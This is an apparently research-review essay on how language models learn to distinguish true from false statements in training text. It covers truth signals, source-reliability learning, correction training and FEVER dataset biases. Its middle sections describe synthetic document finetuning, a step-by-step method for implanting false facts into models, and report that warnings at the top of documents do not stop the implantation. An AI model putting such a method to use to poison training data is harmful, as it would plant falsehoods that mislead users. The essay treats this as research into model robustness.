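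Another control is more favourable to Krestnikov's idea. It replaces the random draw between false rules with a selector, so the network can learn which false rule goes with which problem. The errors are as varied as before but predictable. Krestnikov reports that the aggregate share shifted, so the predictability of errors may matter as well as their variety. But the two sets of training text were not matched in other respects, and the share was below the level that frequency alone would give, for a reason he has not found. He now offers compression as one interpretation of the shift.

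This difference matters considerably in practice for corrections, because errors about health or history are seldom random. People in one region, period or political camp tend to make the same errors, and a network can usually identify the group from the text. Such errors vary across the whole collection but are predictable in context, like those of the learnable selector. The 59.0% figure comes from the kind of error that is hardest to predict, so truth probably has less of an advantage over real misinformation.

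### When the text checks the answer

None of the training text described so far contains anything like a correction. The nearest variant, which Krestnikov now keeps in an appendix, adds a check to each solution. For an equation, for instance, the check consists of substituting the result back in and stating the remainder, which is zero if the solution is correct and an awkward number that depends on the details of the problem if it follows the coherent false rule.

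| Parameters | Pair accuracy with check | Pair accuracy without check |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 70.9% | 47.2% |
| 12 million | 64.2% | 49.6% |
| 86 million | 60.5% | 51.4% |

The check apparently restored a preference for correct solutions that the coherent rule had removed. However, Krestnikov measured this variant only by pair accuracy, so nobody knows what share of the probability the correct solutions received. He also chose not to interpret the decline in larger networks. In his other experiments, the gap between pair accuracy and aggregate share shrinks as networks get larger, which alone could produce such a decline. Only two of the ten networks had 86 million parameters.

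A more basic reason for caution is that the score covers the whole solution, including the check, and "remainder zero" is easier to predict than an arbitrary number. A network can therefore favour the correct version just because its last line is more predictable. A control in the March version supports this reading. When Krestnikov gave the same small networks ordinary problems without a check, they preferred the correct solution in only 43.3% of pairs, even though their training data included thousands of calculations in which the false rule visibly failed.

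Results for the separate types of problem support the same conclusion. Pair accuracy was 95.8% for arithmetic that the text checked by undoing it step by step, because the false rule left fractions where there should have been whole numbers. It was 34.8% for tangent lines, where the text compared a prediction with a nearby point on the curve. Even a correct tangent line misses the curve slightly, and Krestnikov suggests that the networks learned to associate the false rule with the smaller gap, a regularity in the checks that favoured the wrong answer.

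An earlier experiment in the March version has a form close to a fact-check. A solution using the false rule predicts a total of 40, and the next line gives somebody's count of 50 items. Krestnikov expected these clashes to make the false rule harder to store. They hardly did, because the rule a × (b − 1) always falls short by exactly a, so the networks could learn both the rule and the size of the discrepancy. On plain problems afterwards, they preferred the correct solution about 49% of the time. The figure was 48.2% when each discrepancy came with a different excuse, and 49.7% when all of them came with one standard correction.

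This is a small-scale example of what the deflationary hypothesis predicts. The networks learned what contradicts the false rule, and by how much, without favoring the correct one. But they had only 3.5 million parameters, and those trained on the longer texts with excuses and corrections were still far from fully trained. The text also never stated in words that the false rule was false. A model that can understand language gets more information from "this method gives the wrong answer, use the other one" than from two conflicting numbers.

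### How a network comes to register a falsehood

Krestnikov measured what networks prefer but did not examine their internal activations. Ravfogel and colleagues did examine activations, and they explain how a signal for falsehood arises from the way falsehoods cluster. In their examples about France's capital and Churchill's nationality, if the first attribute is wrong, the second is random. This explanation does not require errors to be hard to compress.

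They worked out the mechanism in a network with a single layer. When it reaches the second subject, it averages contributions from everything it has read so far. A contribution is a vector, a list of numbers, and training gives the vectors the following form:

- "France's capital" adds the vector for the attribute it remembers, "Paris", and subtracts its own.
- "Paris" adds the vector for the subject it belongs to, "France's capital", and subtracts its own.

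For a true pair the two contributions cancel completely if all four parts are equally strong. With "Rome" in place of "Paris", the second contribution becomes "Italy's capital" minus "Rome". Nothing cancels, and four pieces are left over. In general, if α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the two subject parts and β₁ and β₂ those of the two attribute parts, the squared length of the sum is greater for a false pair by

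2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂

The network then applies layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. After a true pair, the vector contains little besides the component for "British", so that component is large and the prediction is confident. A false pair leaves other components that take up much of the fixed length, which makes the "British" component small. In the idealised version, it is only as large as the component for "Paris", the attribute the network had predicted earlier.

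Rescaling also makes any component that was the same in every example, such as the marker for a token's position, larger after a true pair than after a false one. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, can then separate true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can do this before rescaling at the first attribute of their idealised network.

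So the signal reflects a mismatch between what the network has memorised and the text it is given. This explains why learning has two phases. The signal can appear only after the network has memorised that France's capital is Paris, because until then it has nothing to compare "Rome" with. The mismatch also explains why the network needs no cues of style or vocabulary, and why it treats as true whatever its training text repeated most often.

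The network also needs some false examples in training. The signal still appeared when one example in a thousand was false, though later than with one in a hundred. It did not appear when every example was true and the network could learn its own attention, which sets how much each earlier token counts. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that if the first pair is always true, it carries no useful information, so the network learns to ignore it. Removing every false statement from a training collection might therefore keep a network from learning to check statements. This depends on the network's design, because their theory allows the signal to arise from true examples alone when attention is fixed.

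### From the toy to pretrained models

To get closer to real text, Ravfogel and colleagues trained somewhat larger networks on short English sentences about facts such as where a person works, again pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. As before, the networks memorised the facts quickly and separated true from false later. But each network was trained on only one type of fact, so the experiment does not show that a signal learned from statements about workplaces would also work for detecting false statements about languages.

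They then examined Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developer, EleutherAI, trained it on web text and released copies saved during training. The prompts put four factual statements in a row, after either true or false context. At each stage of training, the researchers measured how often the model completed the last fact correctly and how well a probe could distinguish true context from false. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

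| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 | 0.329 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The last column is the difference in entropy between the model's predictions after false and after true context. Between steps 80,000 and 143,000 this difference grew by about a quarter, while the share of facts the model could complete rose by only five percentage points. This resembles the second phase of the toy model, and the order of events is roughly the same, but in Pythia the phases overlap. The probe was already well above chance at step 10,000, when the model could complete just over half of the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues think the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout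 a real model's training. They also found no sign that layer normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers, so the mechanism is apparently different from the toy model's.

Researchers tested whether the signal affects the output in Llama 3 8B, the model that gave less probability to a correct answer after false sentences. They calculated the difference between its average activations for true and for false statements, then added three times that difference to the activations in the eleventh layer. The correct answer became more probable, even after false context, which would not happen if the signal merely accompanied the prediction. However, the test used only sentences about which language a person speaks, with false versions made by swapping in another language. A model that knows the fact can easily detect such an error. A popular misconception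 is harder to detect because training text often presents it as true.

Small networks acquire the signal when falsehoods cluster in their training text. Large models trained on web text have a similar signal, but they may have acquired it for other reasons. Nobody has tested the cause by training Pythia or Llama twice, once on text in which falsehoods cluster and once on text in which they do not.

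### Truthful personas, an earlier account

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the idea that truth comes in clusters. In its account, the clusters are groups of sources. It calls these sources agents, and they include authors and outlets. No agent is right about everything, but those that tend to be right may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to recognise such a group, or persona, can continue a text as a member would, even on a topic where it has read little from that particular source.

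Joshi and colleagues based their evidence partly on Alpaca, an early model finetuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to follow instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe on Alpaca's activations predicted whether its answer would be truthful before it had written any of it. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. Since the activations came from the question alone, Joshi and colleagues think the probe picked up the question's style or a false assumption built into it.

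They also finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. The proportion of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automatic judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to human graders. Finetuning on untruthful answers lowered the automatic score to 9.8%, while finetuning on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement. The training answers could not have taught the model the facts needed for the test, so it must have learned something more general.

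The improvement on TruthfulQA need not have come from a truthful persona. Joshi and colleagues note that many of its questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve a good deal just by contradicting the question. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within a margin of error of more than ten points. Untruthful finetuning lowered it to 30.7%, so it was easier to make the model generally untruthful than truthful.

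Their arithmetic experiment directly controlled how truthful each source was. Each line of training text named an agent and gave an equation with an invented operator. Each operator had two possible meanings, so 3 and 2 might give 5 under one and 1 under the other. The researchers randomly chose one meaning of each operator to count as true. In one collection, two agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the comparison collection, the agents were truthful on separate sets of operators, so no group was generally reliable.

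Small networks trained on the first collection generalized an agent's reliability to operators they had never seen that agent use. A probe could also predict whether the networks' answers would be true, even for operators not used to fit the probe. Without a reliable group of agents, both the generalization and the prediction were harder, and the probability of the true answer varied widely.

But the researchers assigned the label "true" at random. They could have swapped the labels afterwards, and the same networks would have carried over untruthfulness instead. A network learns from such data that sources fall into camps, but not which camp is right. It faces the same difficulty with solutions that follow Krestnikov's coherent false rule and with authors who share the same errors. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most domain experts accept. By that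 definition, a truthful persona in 1982 would have wrongly blamed ulcers on stress.

Ravfogel and colleagues have since shown that a network can form a truth signal from how statements cluster, without recognisable sources. This weakens the case for the persona account as the only explanation, though both mechanisms could operate in the same model. Finetuning experiments are a better way to test whether a model learns to trust particular sources.

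### Does a debunking article fit the pattern?

In both accounts, a model benefits from detecting whether a passage is reliable or unreliable throughout. A debunking article appears to be neither, because it surrounds a false claim with true ones, which often begin in the next sentence.

An example of 100 pages, each with two statements, illustrates how this affects the incentive. It assumes, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' idealised case, that a random attribute is almost never correct by chance. Both statements are true on 90 pages, and the first statement is false on the other 10.

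If these 10 are all rumour pages, on which the second statement is also false, recognising the first falsehood saves an average of 0.47 bits per page. If five are debunkings, on which a true statement follows, the saving drops to 0.19 bits, because a false statement is now equally likely to be followed by a true or a false one. If all 10 are debunkings, the saving is zero, because the second statement is true on every page and a model can predict it without checking the first. If every falsehood in a collection were promptly corrected, detecting falsehoods would not help a model predict the text in this way.

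In the mixed case, wording can help a model tell debunkings from rumours. Suppose the five debunkings introduce the claim with "it is a myth that" and the rumours don't. Recognising falsehoods then saves an average of 0.28 bits per page, because the model no longer confuses the two kinds of page. All of this saving comes from the pages without the phrase. On a debunking page, the phrase already shows that the claim is false and that the truth will follow, so checking the claim adds nothing. Corrections would then support truth tracking mainly by being distinguishable from the rumours, which provide the training signal.

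One can object that the calculation treats the quoted myth as one of the article's own statements. An author who writes "many people believe that stress causes most ulcers" has written something true. If quoted myths are counted this way, a careful fact-check is true throughout and fits the clustering condition well. It also fits the persona account, in which the fact-checker is a reliable source quoting an unreliable one.

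Whether a model counts this way depends on what it has learned about quotation and denial. The one-layer network can't do it, because the mismatch between "France's capital" and "Rome" is the same whether the author asserts the sentence or mocks it. Such a network would treat a debunking as unreliable text and become less confident in the true statements that follow. A larger model could learn to disregard the mismatch after a phrase such as "it is a myth that", because that would help it predict fact-checks. We can't assume it would, though, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than guessing on negated sentences.

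The Llama experiment presented its false sentences as plain assertions, so it does not show how a model responds to false sentences labelled as false. Repeating it with the same sentences introduced as myths would show whether a correct answer still loses probability. If the drop were as large, the false content would explain it, and the correction around that content would have no effect.

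## Finetuning on conflicting documents and on documents marked as false

Unlike a small network trained on invented equations, a pretrained model has already learned many facts that new documents can contradict. Researchers can therefore finetune it on documents that conflict with each other, or with what it has already learned, and test which ones it internalises, meaning that it treats their content as true when answering later questions. For example, a model that had internalised the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would give a visitor directions to Rome, while a model that had only memorised it could repeat the sentence and still give directions to Paris.

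Correction text could teach a model which sources to rely on, and it could also keep the model from internalising the false claims the text quotes. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly with artificial documents.

### Random strings as sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn to rely on one source more than another when only a meaningless string of letters distinguishes them.

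The data covers 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, on topics such as occupation, nationality and century of birth. Random aliases replace most of the names. Some documents are definitions, which consist of a tag, an alias and a name. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", xyz is the alias and qwerty is a tag that plays the role of the source. The other documents each contain a question and its answer, and use only the alias, as in "What did xyz do? Queen". Definitions and questions are always in separate documents, so the model has to connect them through what it has stored in its parameters.

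The researchers finetuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

- In stage one, the model trained on definitions and questions together. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, one might link the alias abc to Socrates while an answer placed abc in the UK.
- In stage two, the model trained only on definitions, for new aliases and new people. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, and there were no answers to show which were right.

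The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. The model's answers matched an alias's definition more often when that definition had the reliable tag. The tags were random and changed in each of the 20 runs, so the difference can only have come from stage one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later documents. They describe the difference as small but significant. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, though the model was less accurate on those questions overall.

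The model's training loss was almost the same for reliable and unreliable definitions, but it made less use of the unreliable ones. A low loss on a text therefore does not show that a model has internalised it. Internalising the reliable definitions did not lower the loss in stage two, which had no questions to answer, so the model was applying something that had lowered its loss earlier in training.

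Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect was first noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The researchers had expected this, because a model can't detect that a definition contradicts an answer unless it has learned, for instance, that Socrates did not live in the UK. A much smaller network trained from scratch on number puzzles, which require no such knowledge, also showed a weak effect. Size may therefore matter mainly because larger models have learned more facts.

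### Reputation against evidence

Other experiments used tags that were sometimes wrong. When a tag was right only half the time, it had no effect, and the model internalised definitions according to whether they agreed with the answers it trained on. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model internalised the wrong definitions with that tag more than the correct definitions with the unreliable tag. The tag's overall reliability had more influence than the training answers that contradicted those wrong definitions.

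The tag's position also mattered. When the tag came after both the alias and the name, the effect disappeared on direct questions about the name and was weaker on the others. One possible explanation is that a language model in training predicts the name before it reaches the tag, so training on the name's tokens changes the model in the same way whichever tag follows.

In this experiment, the network learned something different from a verdict placed before a claim than from one placed after it. If ordinary text works the same way, the word "Retracted" before a title could affect how a model stores the article, while a rebuttal that quotes a claim and then rejects it would have less effect on how the model stores the claim. The rebuttal can still teach the model what to say after the claim.

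### A tag the model had never seen

In stage two, some definitions carried a third tag that had not appeared in stage one. On direct questions about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. One would have expected it to internalise the new tag's definitions less, since stage one had provided no information about their source.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. Stage one may have mainly taught the model to distrust a source, and some of that distrust may have spread to the other familiar tag. The order of training also seems to matter, because the reliable tag did best when the researchers combined both stages into one. The evidence is therefore stronger that the model distinguishes the two familiar tags than that it gives extra trust to a source with a good record.

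The researchers found some evidence about how the difference arises. After stage one, they compared the gradient of a new definition with the gradients of the matching questions. The two pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, so a training step on the definition was also more likely to improve the answers. Why training produces this alignment is still unclear.

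The tag probably has its effect when the model learns a definition, rather than when it answers a question. The researchers tested whether the model instead stores every definition and checks its source when answering. With the tag in its usual place at the front, probes on the model's activations could not identify which tag had introduced an alias. If the tag does act during learning, a model that later learns a source was unreliable might still keep what it had already taken from that source.

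### Newspapers and novels

Real documents rarely have a tag that identifies a source so neatly, but they differ in style. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether style affects which of two conflicting accounts a model adopts. The researchers invented 1,000 people, each with two conflicting versions of five facts: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. For each person, five biographies in one style gave the first version, and five in another style gave the second. After finetuning LLaMA 2 7B on all the biographies, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to two short sentences, one for each version.

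| Styles compared | Pairs in which the first style's version was more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

A model with no preference would score 50%. The preference varied widely between kinds of fact. Newspapers beat novels in 80.1% of pairs about birth dates but in only 55.0% of pairs about employers. Newspapers still won 64.8% of the time when Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences like a novel, so the style of those sentences does not explain the preference. In Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

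Li and colleagues suspected that models prefer formal styles because formal texts usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added biographies in a neutral style, most of which agreed with one of the groups. For the others, the training data contained only the two conflicting accounts. If the model preferred one group's account of these people, it must have applied what it had learned about that group from the other people's biographies.

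The preference was close to 50% when both groups had equal support, and it rose as the support became more one-sided. The same happened when the two groups were issues of one publication with volume numbers below and above 1,000, so the model could learn a rule about numbers as well as a list of names.

The researchers could also change the model's pretrained preference for newspapers. The model no longer favoured newspapers when the neutral biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it favoured novels when nine out of ten biographies supported them.

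### When the other texts are wrong

In both experiments, the model learned to rely on whatever agreed with the rest of its training text, which isn't the same as preferring truth. The people in Li and colleagues' biographies don't exist, so neither version of their lives is true. An alias in the other experiment stands for Cleopatra only because other documents treat it that way.

Agreement between sources is a reasonable guide to truth when they make independent mistakes, but it also rewards copying. Suppose that most texts give the right answer to 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A careful source that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, agrees with them on 66% of the questions (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A model that judged sources by agreement would prefer one that copies the usual answer, which agrees on every question but is right on only 70% of them.

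By the same standard, a model trained on text up to 1985 would have relied least on the few sources that supported the bacterial theory of ulcers. A coherent falsehood repeated in enough documents can also look reliable, because those documents agree with one another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

Fact-checkers usually write about claims that many other pages repeat, so they disagree with those pages on the claims they check. A model could still learn to rely on fact-checkers if their articles agree with encyclopedias, official statistics and later reporting on most other points. The influence of corrections may therefore depend on this wider agreement.

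### Sources in ordinary training text

Both experiments used artificial data and models that are small and old by the standards of 2026. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a later benchmark for media literacy, points out that developers ordinarily mix pretraining documents together without information about where they came from. It argues that any ability to distinguish sources must therefore rest mainly on superficial features of style. That would fit the preference for newspapers and good spelling.

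Developers could add the missing information. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address at the start of the document, which made training more efficient in models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The paper also tried replacing the addresses with hashes, codes that reveal nothing about the site, and concluded that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A random tag in the alias experiment works in much the same way. But the paper measured general performance, not which of two conflicting claims the models internalised.

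*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) studies finetuning on common-sense questions whose annotations vary in reliability, and argues that reliable metadata can silently control a model's behaviour.

### Implanting a false fact

To test whether a warning protects a model from a false document, researchers first need documents that instill the falsehood when they carry no warning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic document finetuning, a three-step method for making a model treat a chosen falsehood as true.

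1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model turns this description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. Each is about 500 tokens long.
3. The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetune the target model on the mixture. In most of the experiments, this was Llama 3.3 70B, with one false fact at a time.

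They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds. Some concerned events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others concerned earlier events that the model might have read about. "Subtle" facts were plausible technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" facts, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

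Models firmly adopted the more plausible falsehoods. A model trained on documents that gave 450°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes, instead of 350°F, also used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven. Models kept most of the implanted facts after debating another model, and even when told that they had just been trained on something false. They adopted egregious falsehoods less firmly. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

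However, testing with direct questions alone can overstate how far a falsehood spreads. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on unmarked false documents and tested them with direct questions and a card game about capital cities. Where they highlight the largest difference, the models chose the false answer to direct questions in 95.8% to 100% of cases, but their false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on matching true documents. The variety of the documents may partly explain why the implanted facts in *Believe It or Not* spread further. In that paper's experiments, more varied documents hardly changed direct answers but made models much better at using a fact in indirect questions.

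Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the apparent credibility of a document matters. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented but believable, or absent. Models learned the false facts equally well from all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday language made them learn the facts less well on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

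This result can be reconciled with the two earlier experiments, which gave the model conflicting accounts and some evidence about which source agreed with other text. Here all 40,000 documents gave the same account, and nothing in the finetuning data linked famous institutions with accuracy. A model may learn to choose between sources that disagree and still accept an account that every new document repeats.

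### Warnings at the top of the document

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues tested putting a warning at the top of every synthetic document. The shortest version said that the document was synthetic and that somebody had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the story and identified the false parts. A third presented the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

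The warnings weakened only the egregious facts. They had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, even when they were longer or more conspicuous. Warnings in synthetic chats gave the same result, whether in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply.

When the researchers asked the model whether a document with one of these warnings was trustworthy, it easily identified the disclaimer and classified the document as false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as highly artificial, yet training on them still changed its answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that during training a model either doesn't use its ability to recognise falsehood, or uses it and internalises the content anyway.

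The training loss gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a false document about baking depends on the temperature at 20 points, and the model initially gives the false figure a probability of 5% at each. Raising this to 95% reduces the loss by 4.2 bits each time, or about 85 bits per document. The model can get this full reduction either by learning that cakes bake at 450°F or by learning that documents with this warning give that temperature.

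The two lessons have different losses only on documents without the warning. An unmarked recipe with the correct temperature would add about 4.2 bits to the loss of the general lesson at each mention, without penalising the narrower one. But ordinary web pages chosen without regard to subject will contain few such recipes, so the finetuning data does little to train the model to limit the false fact to documents with the warning. In the alias experiment, by contrast, thousands of answers contradicted the definitions that carried the unreliable tag.

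Adding unmarked, accurate documents on the same subject would test this explanation. Another result shows that a model can tie some of what it learns to a marker. Slocum and colleagues normally put a special marker at the start of each synthetic document and left it out of the loss. With this marker, the finetuned models brought up the implanted subject less often in unrelated conversations, but when the subject did come up, their answers were largely unchanged and still false.

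The documents in these experiments also differ from a typical fact-check, in which most of the text is accurate. They put a warning above 500 tokens of consistent falsehood, which makes them more like a retracted article that stays online in full under a notice.

### Pretending, fiction and expert denials

An instruction did work when Slocum and colleagues placed it at the start of training chats. The instruction gave the false story, labeled it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the implanted answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents prevented implantation of the egregious facts but only weakened it for the others on one of the harder tests.

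The researchers think that a model instructed to pretend learns the false story as part of a role, so its usual answers don't change. This resembles the persona account of Joshi and colleagues. A simpler reason may be that the opening instruction contained the whole false story, so the model could predict much of the chat from it and would have had to store less of the story in its parameters. This can't be the full explanation, because the long warnings also summarised the story and did not have the same effect.

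If a role is what matters, familiar framings might work better than simply stating that a text is false. An informal test posted online compared several framings for a single false claim. Flatly denying the claim made little difference. The model adopted the claim considerably less when the document was attributed to a known fiction writer or came with a credible expert's statement that the claim was false.

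The test can't show that the model learned to respond to the framing, since it might have learned only to reject that particular claim. When a commenter raised this objection, the experimenter agreed that this and differences in wording largely explained the result. Any mention of athletics or medals, the subject of the claim, seemed to matter. The idea is still worth testing on many claims, using the same expert statement to reject some and confirm others.

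### What a model does with "not"

A denial can fail to affect what a model learns because the model doesn't process it or because training makes no use of it. In a small experiment that bears on this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped stage one and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", so that a definition either linked an alias to a name or denied the link. The model internalised the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested with direct questions about the name, but not when tested with questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived. The ordinary meaning of "not" therefore made some difference to what the model learned.

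*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models often answer questions with a negation wrongly even though some of their internal components process it correctly. The errors come from attention in the late layers, which promotes simple shortcuts, and switching off that attention greatly improved accuracy. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found one mechanism that suppresses ideas related to what is negated and a more prominent one that represents the whole phrase, including the "not". For "not gas", for example, the second mechanism promotes liquids and solids.

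So a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model missed the word "not". This is consistent with the Llama model, which could recognise a warning when asked about it. But Zhou and colleagues studied how models read a prompt, so their result doesn't show how a denial affects the parameters during training.

Models also make poor use of statements about reliability in a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor whose accuracy was stated. With four options, a predictor with 25% accuracy is no better than chance, so its hint should make no difference. A hint from a predictor with 0% accuracy should make the suggested answer less likely. Both models shifted substantially toward the suggested answer in both cases. A stated accuracy of 1% caused a larger average shift than one of 5%.

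Training can make a marker influence a model far more than such statements do. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. They put the fact each document relied on in a special tag before the document. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

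Sutradhar and Roger also included documents with true facts in the tag, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. A model learns what a tag means from how the following text treats the tagged claim. In their data, the documents always treated the tagged fact as true, even when it was false, and the model learned to do the same. For a tag to work as a warning, the model would presumably need training on thousands of marked claims that later text contradicts. Correction text provides similar examples, but in a far less regular form.

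### Training on claims paired with corrections

Most of these experiments use documents that contain false claims with at most a short warning. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, instead trained models to produce the correction when given a false claim. They collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had judged false, and paired each with a correction based on the fact-checker's work. They mixed these pairs with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so the corrections made up about 5% of the training data.

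On average, four models rejected 76.0% of 200 unseen false claims, up from 45.8%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's misconception questions rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of unseen health claims, 68.5% of scientific ones and 61.8% of political ones.

The models clearly learned something that extends beyond the claims in their training data. But a model that rejected everything would score 100% on the test of unseen claims, because all those claims are false. The gain on TruthfulQA may also come from contradicting the questions, as the gain with Alpaca may have. Raza and colleagues recognise that this training might make models reject legitimate statements that resemble misinformation, but leave that question to later work.

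As with retraction notices, the verdict in the training pairs is always the same, so a model can predict it without distinguishing true claims from false ones. The text of the correction can still teach the model facts, but it could learn to reject claims by their style alone.

Raza and colleagues want models to learn the style of misinformation. They argue that it has recognisable linguistic patterns, such as vague references to experts, emotional language and invented citations, and that training should target these patterns as well as specific falsehoods. This may be useful for filtering out crude misinformation. But it also describes the contradiction pattern, and a model trained this way would count bad phrasing against a true claim.

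Adding more corrections brought diminishing returns. In Mistral 7B, the rejection rate rose from 47.5% without corrections to 64.5% when they made up 2% of the data, 79.0% at 5% and 85.0% at 20%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 55.2% over the same range. More than half of the gain at 5% had already appeared at 2%. This is consistent with the models learning a general tendency to reject claims, but quickly learning a method of judging them would also produce this curve. Adding checked claims that sound false but are true, each with the verdict "true", would help to distinguish between these explanations, because a model could no longer do well on the training data just by rejecting what sounds like misinformation.

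## How well a verdict can be guessed from the claim alone

A model trained on corrections can't learn to reject claims by their style unless style predicts the verdict. To measure how well it does, researchers train claim-only classifiers, which guess the verdict without seeing any evidence. A classifier that does better than always choosing the most common verdict must be using the claim's wording and topic, or prior knowledge of the world.

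### Give-away phrases in FEVER

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, contains short claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences. They made many of the false claims by altering true ones. Each claim comes with evidence and a label for whether that evidence supports it, refutes it or is not enough to decide. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on the claims without the evidence. It chose the correct label for 61.7% of them, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label. The leading system of the time, which also read the evidence, scored only about eight points higher.

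To find the clues, Schuster and colleagues scored each two-word phrase w for each label l by its local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [p(l | w) / p(l)]

Here p(w, l) is the frequency of the phrase in claims with that label, p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have the label, and p(l) is the label's overall share. A phrase gets a high score only if it is common and appears mostly with one label. Most of the highest-scoring phrases for refuted claims were negations.

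| Phrase | Share in refuted claims, training set | Share in refuted claims, development set |
|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 83% | 90% |
| "yet to" | 90% | 96% |
| "refused to" | 87% | 97% |
| "failed to" | 88% | 96% |
| "only ever" | 86% | 82% |
| "unable to" | 89% | 95% |

These phrases come from how the annotators worked. An annotator who needed a false version of "She won the prize" could write "She failed to win the prize". People who spread false claims seldom start from a true sentence and negate it, so negation is probably a much weaker clue outside the dataset. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) describes the bias in FEVER as more problematic than the bias in datasets of naturally occurring claims. In that paper's test, a successor to BERT distinguished supported FEVER claims from refuted ones 79.1% of the time without evidence and 92.2% with it.

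### A test set without the clues

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which a claim's wording gives no clue to its verdict. They took 239 claims with their evidence and wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence for each. For "Tim Roth is an English actor", for example, they wrote "Tim Roth is an American actor" and an invented biography that calls him American. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. Every phrase therefore appears equally often with both labels, and a claim-only classifier can do no better than chance.

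Classifiers that could read the evidence did not do much better. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs with the same two labels to 58.3% on the newly written pairs, and the leading system's fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Both had apparently relied on the claim's wording.

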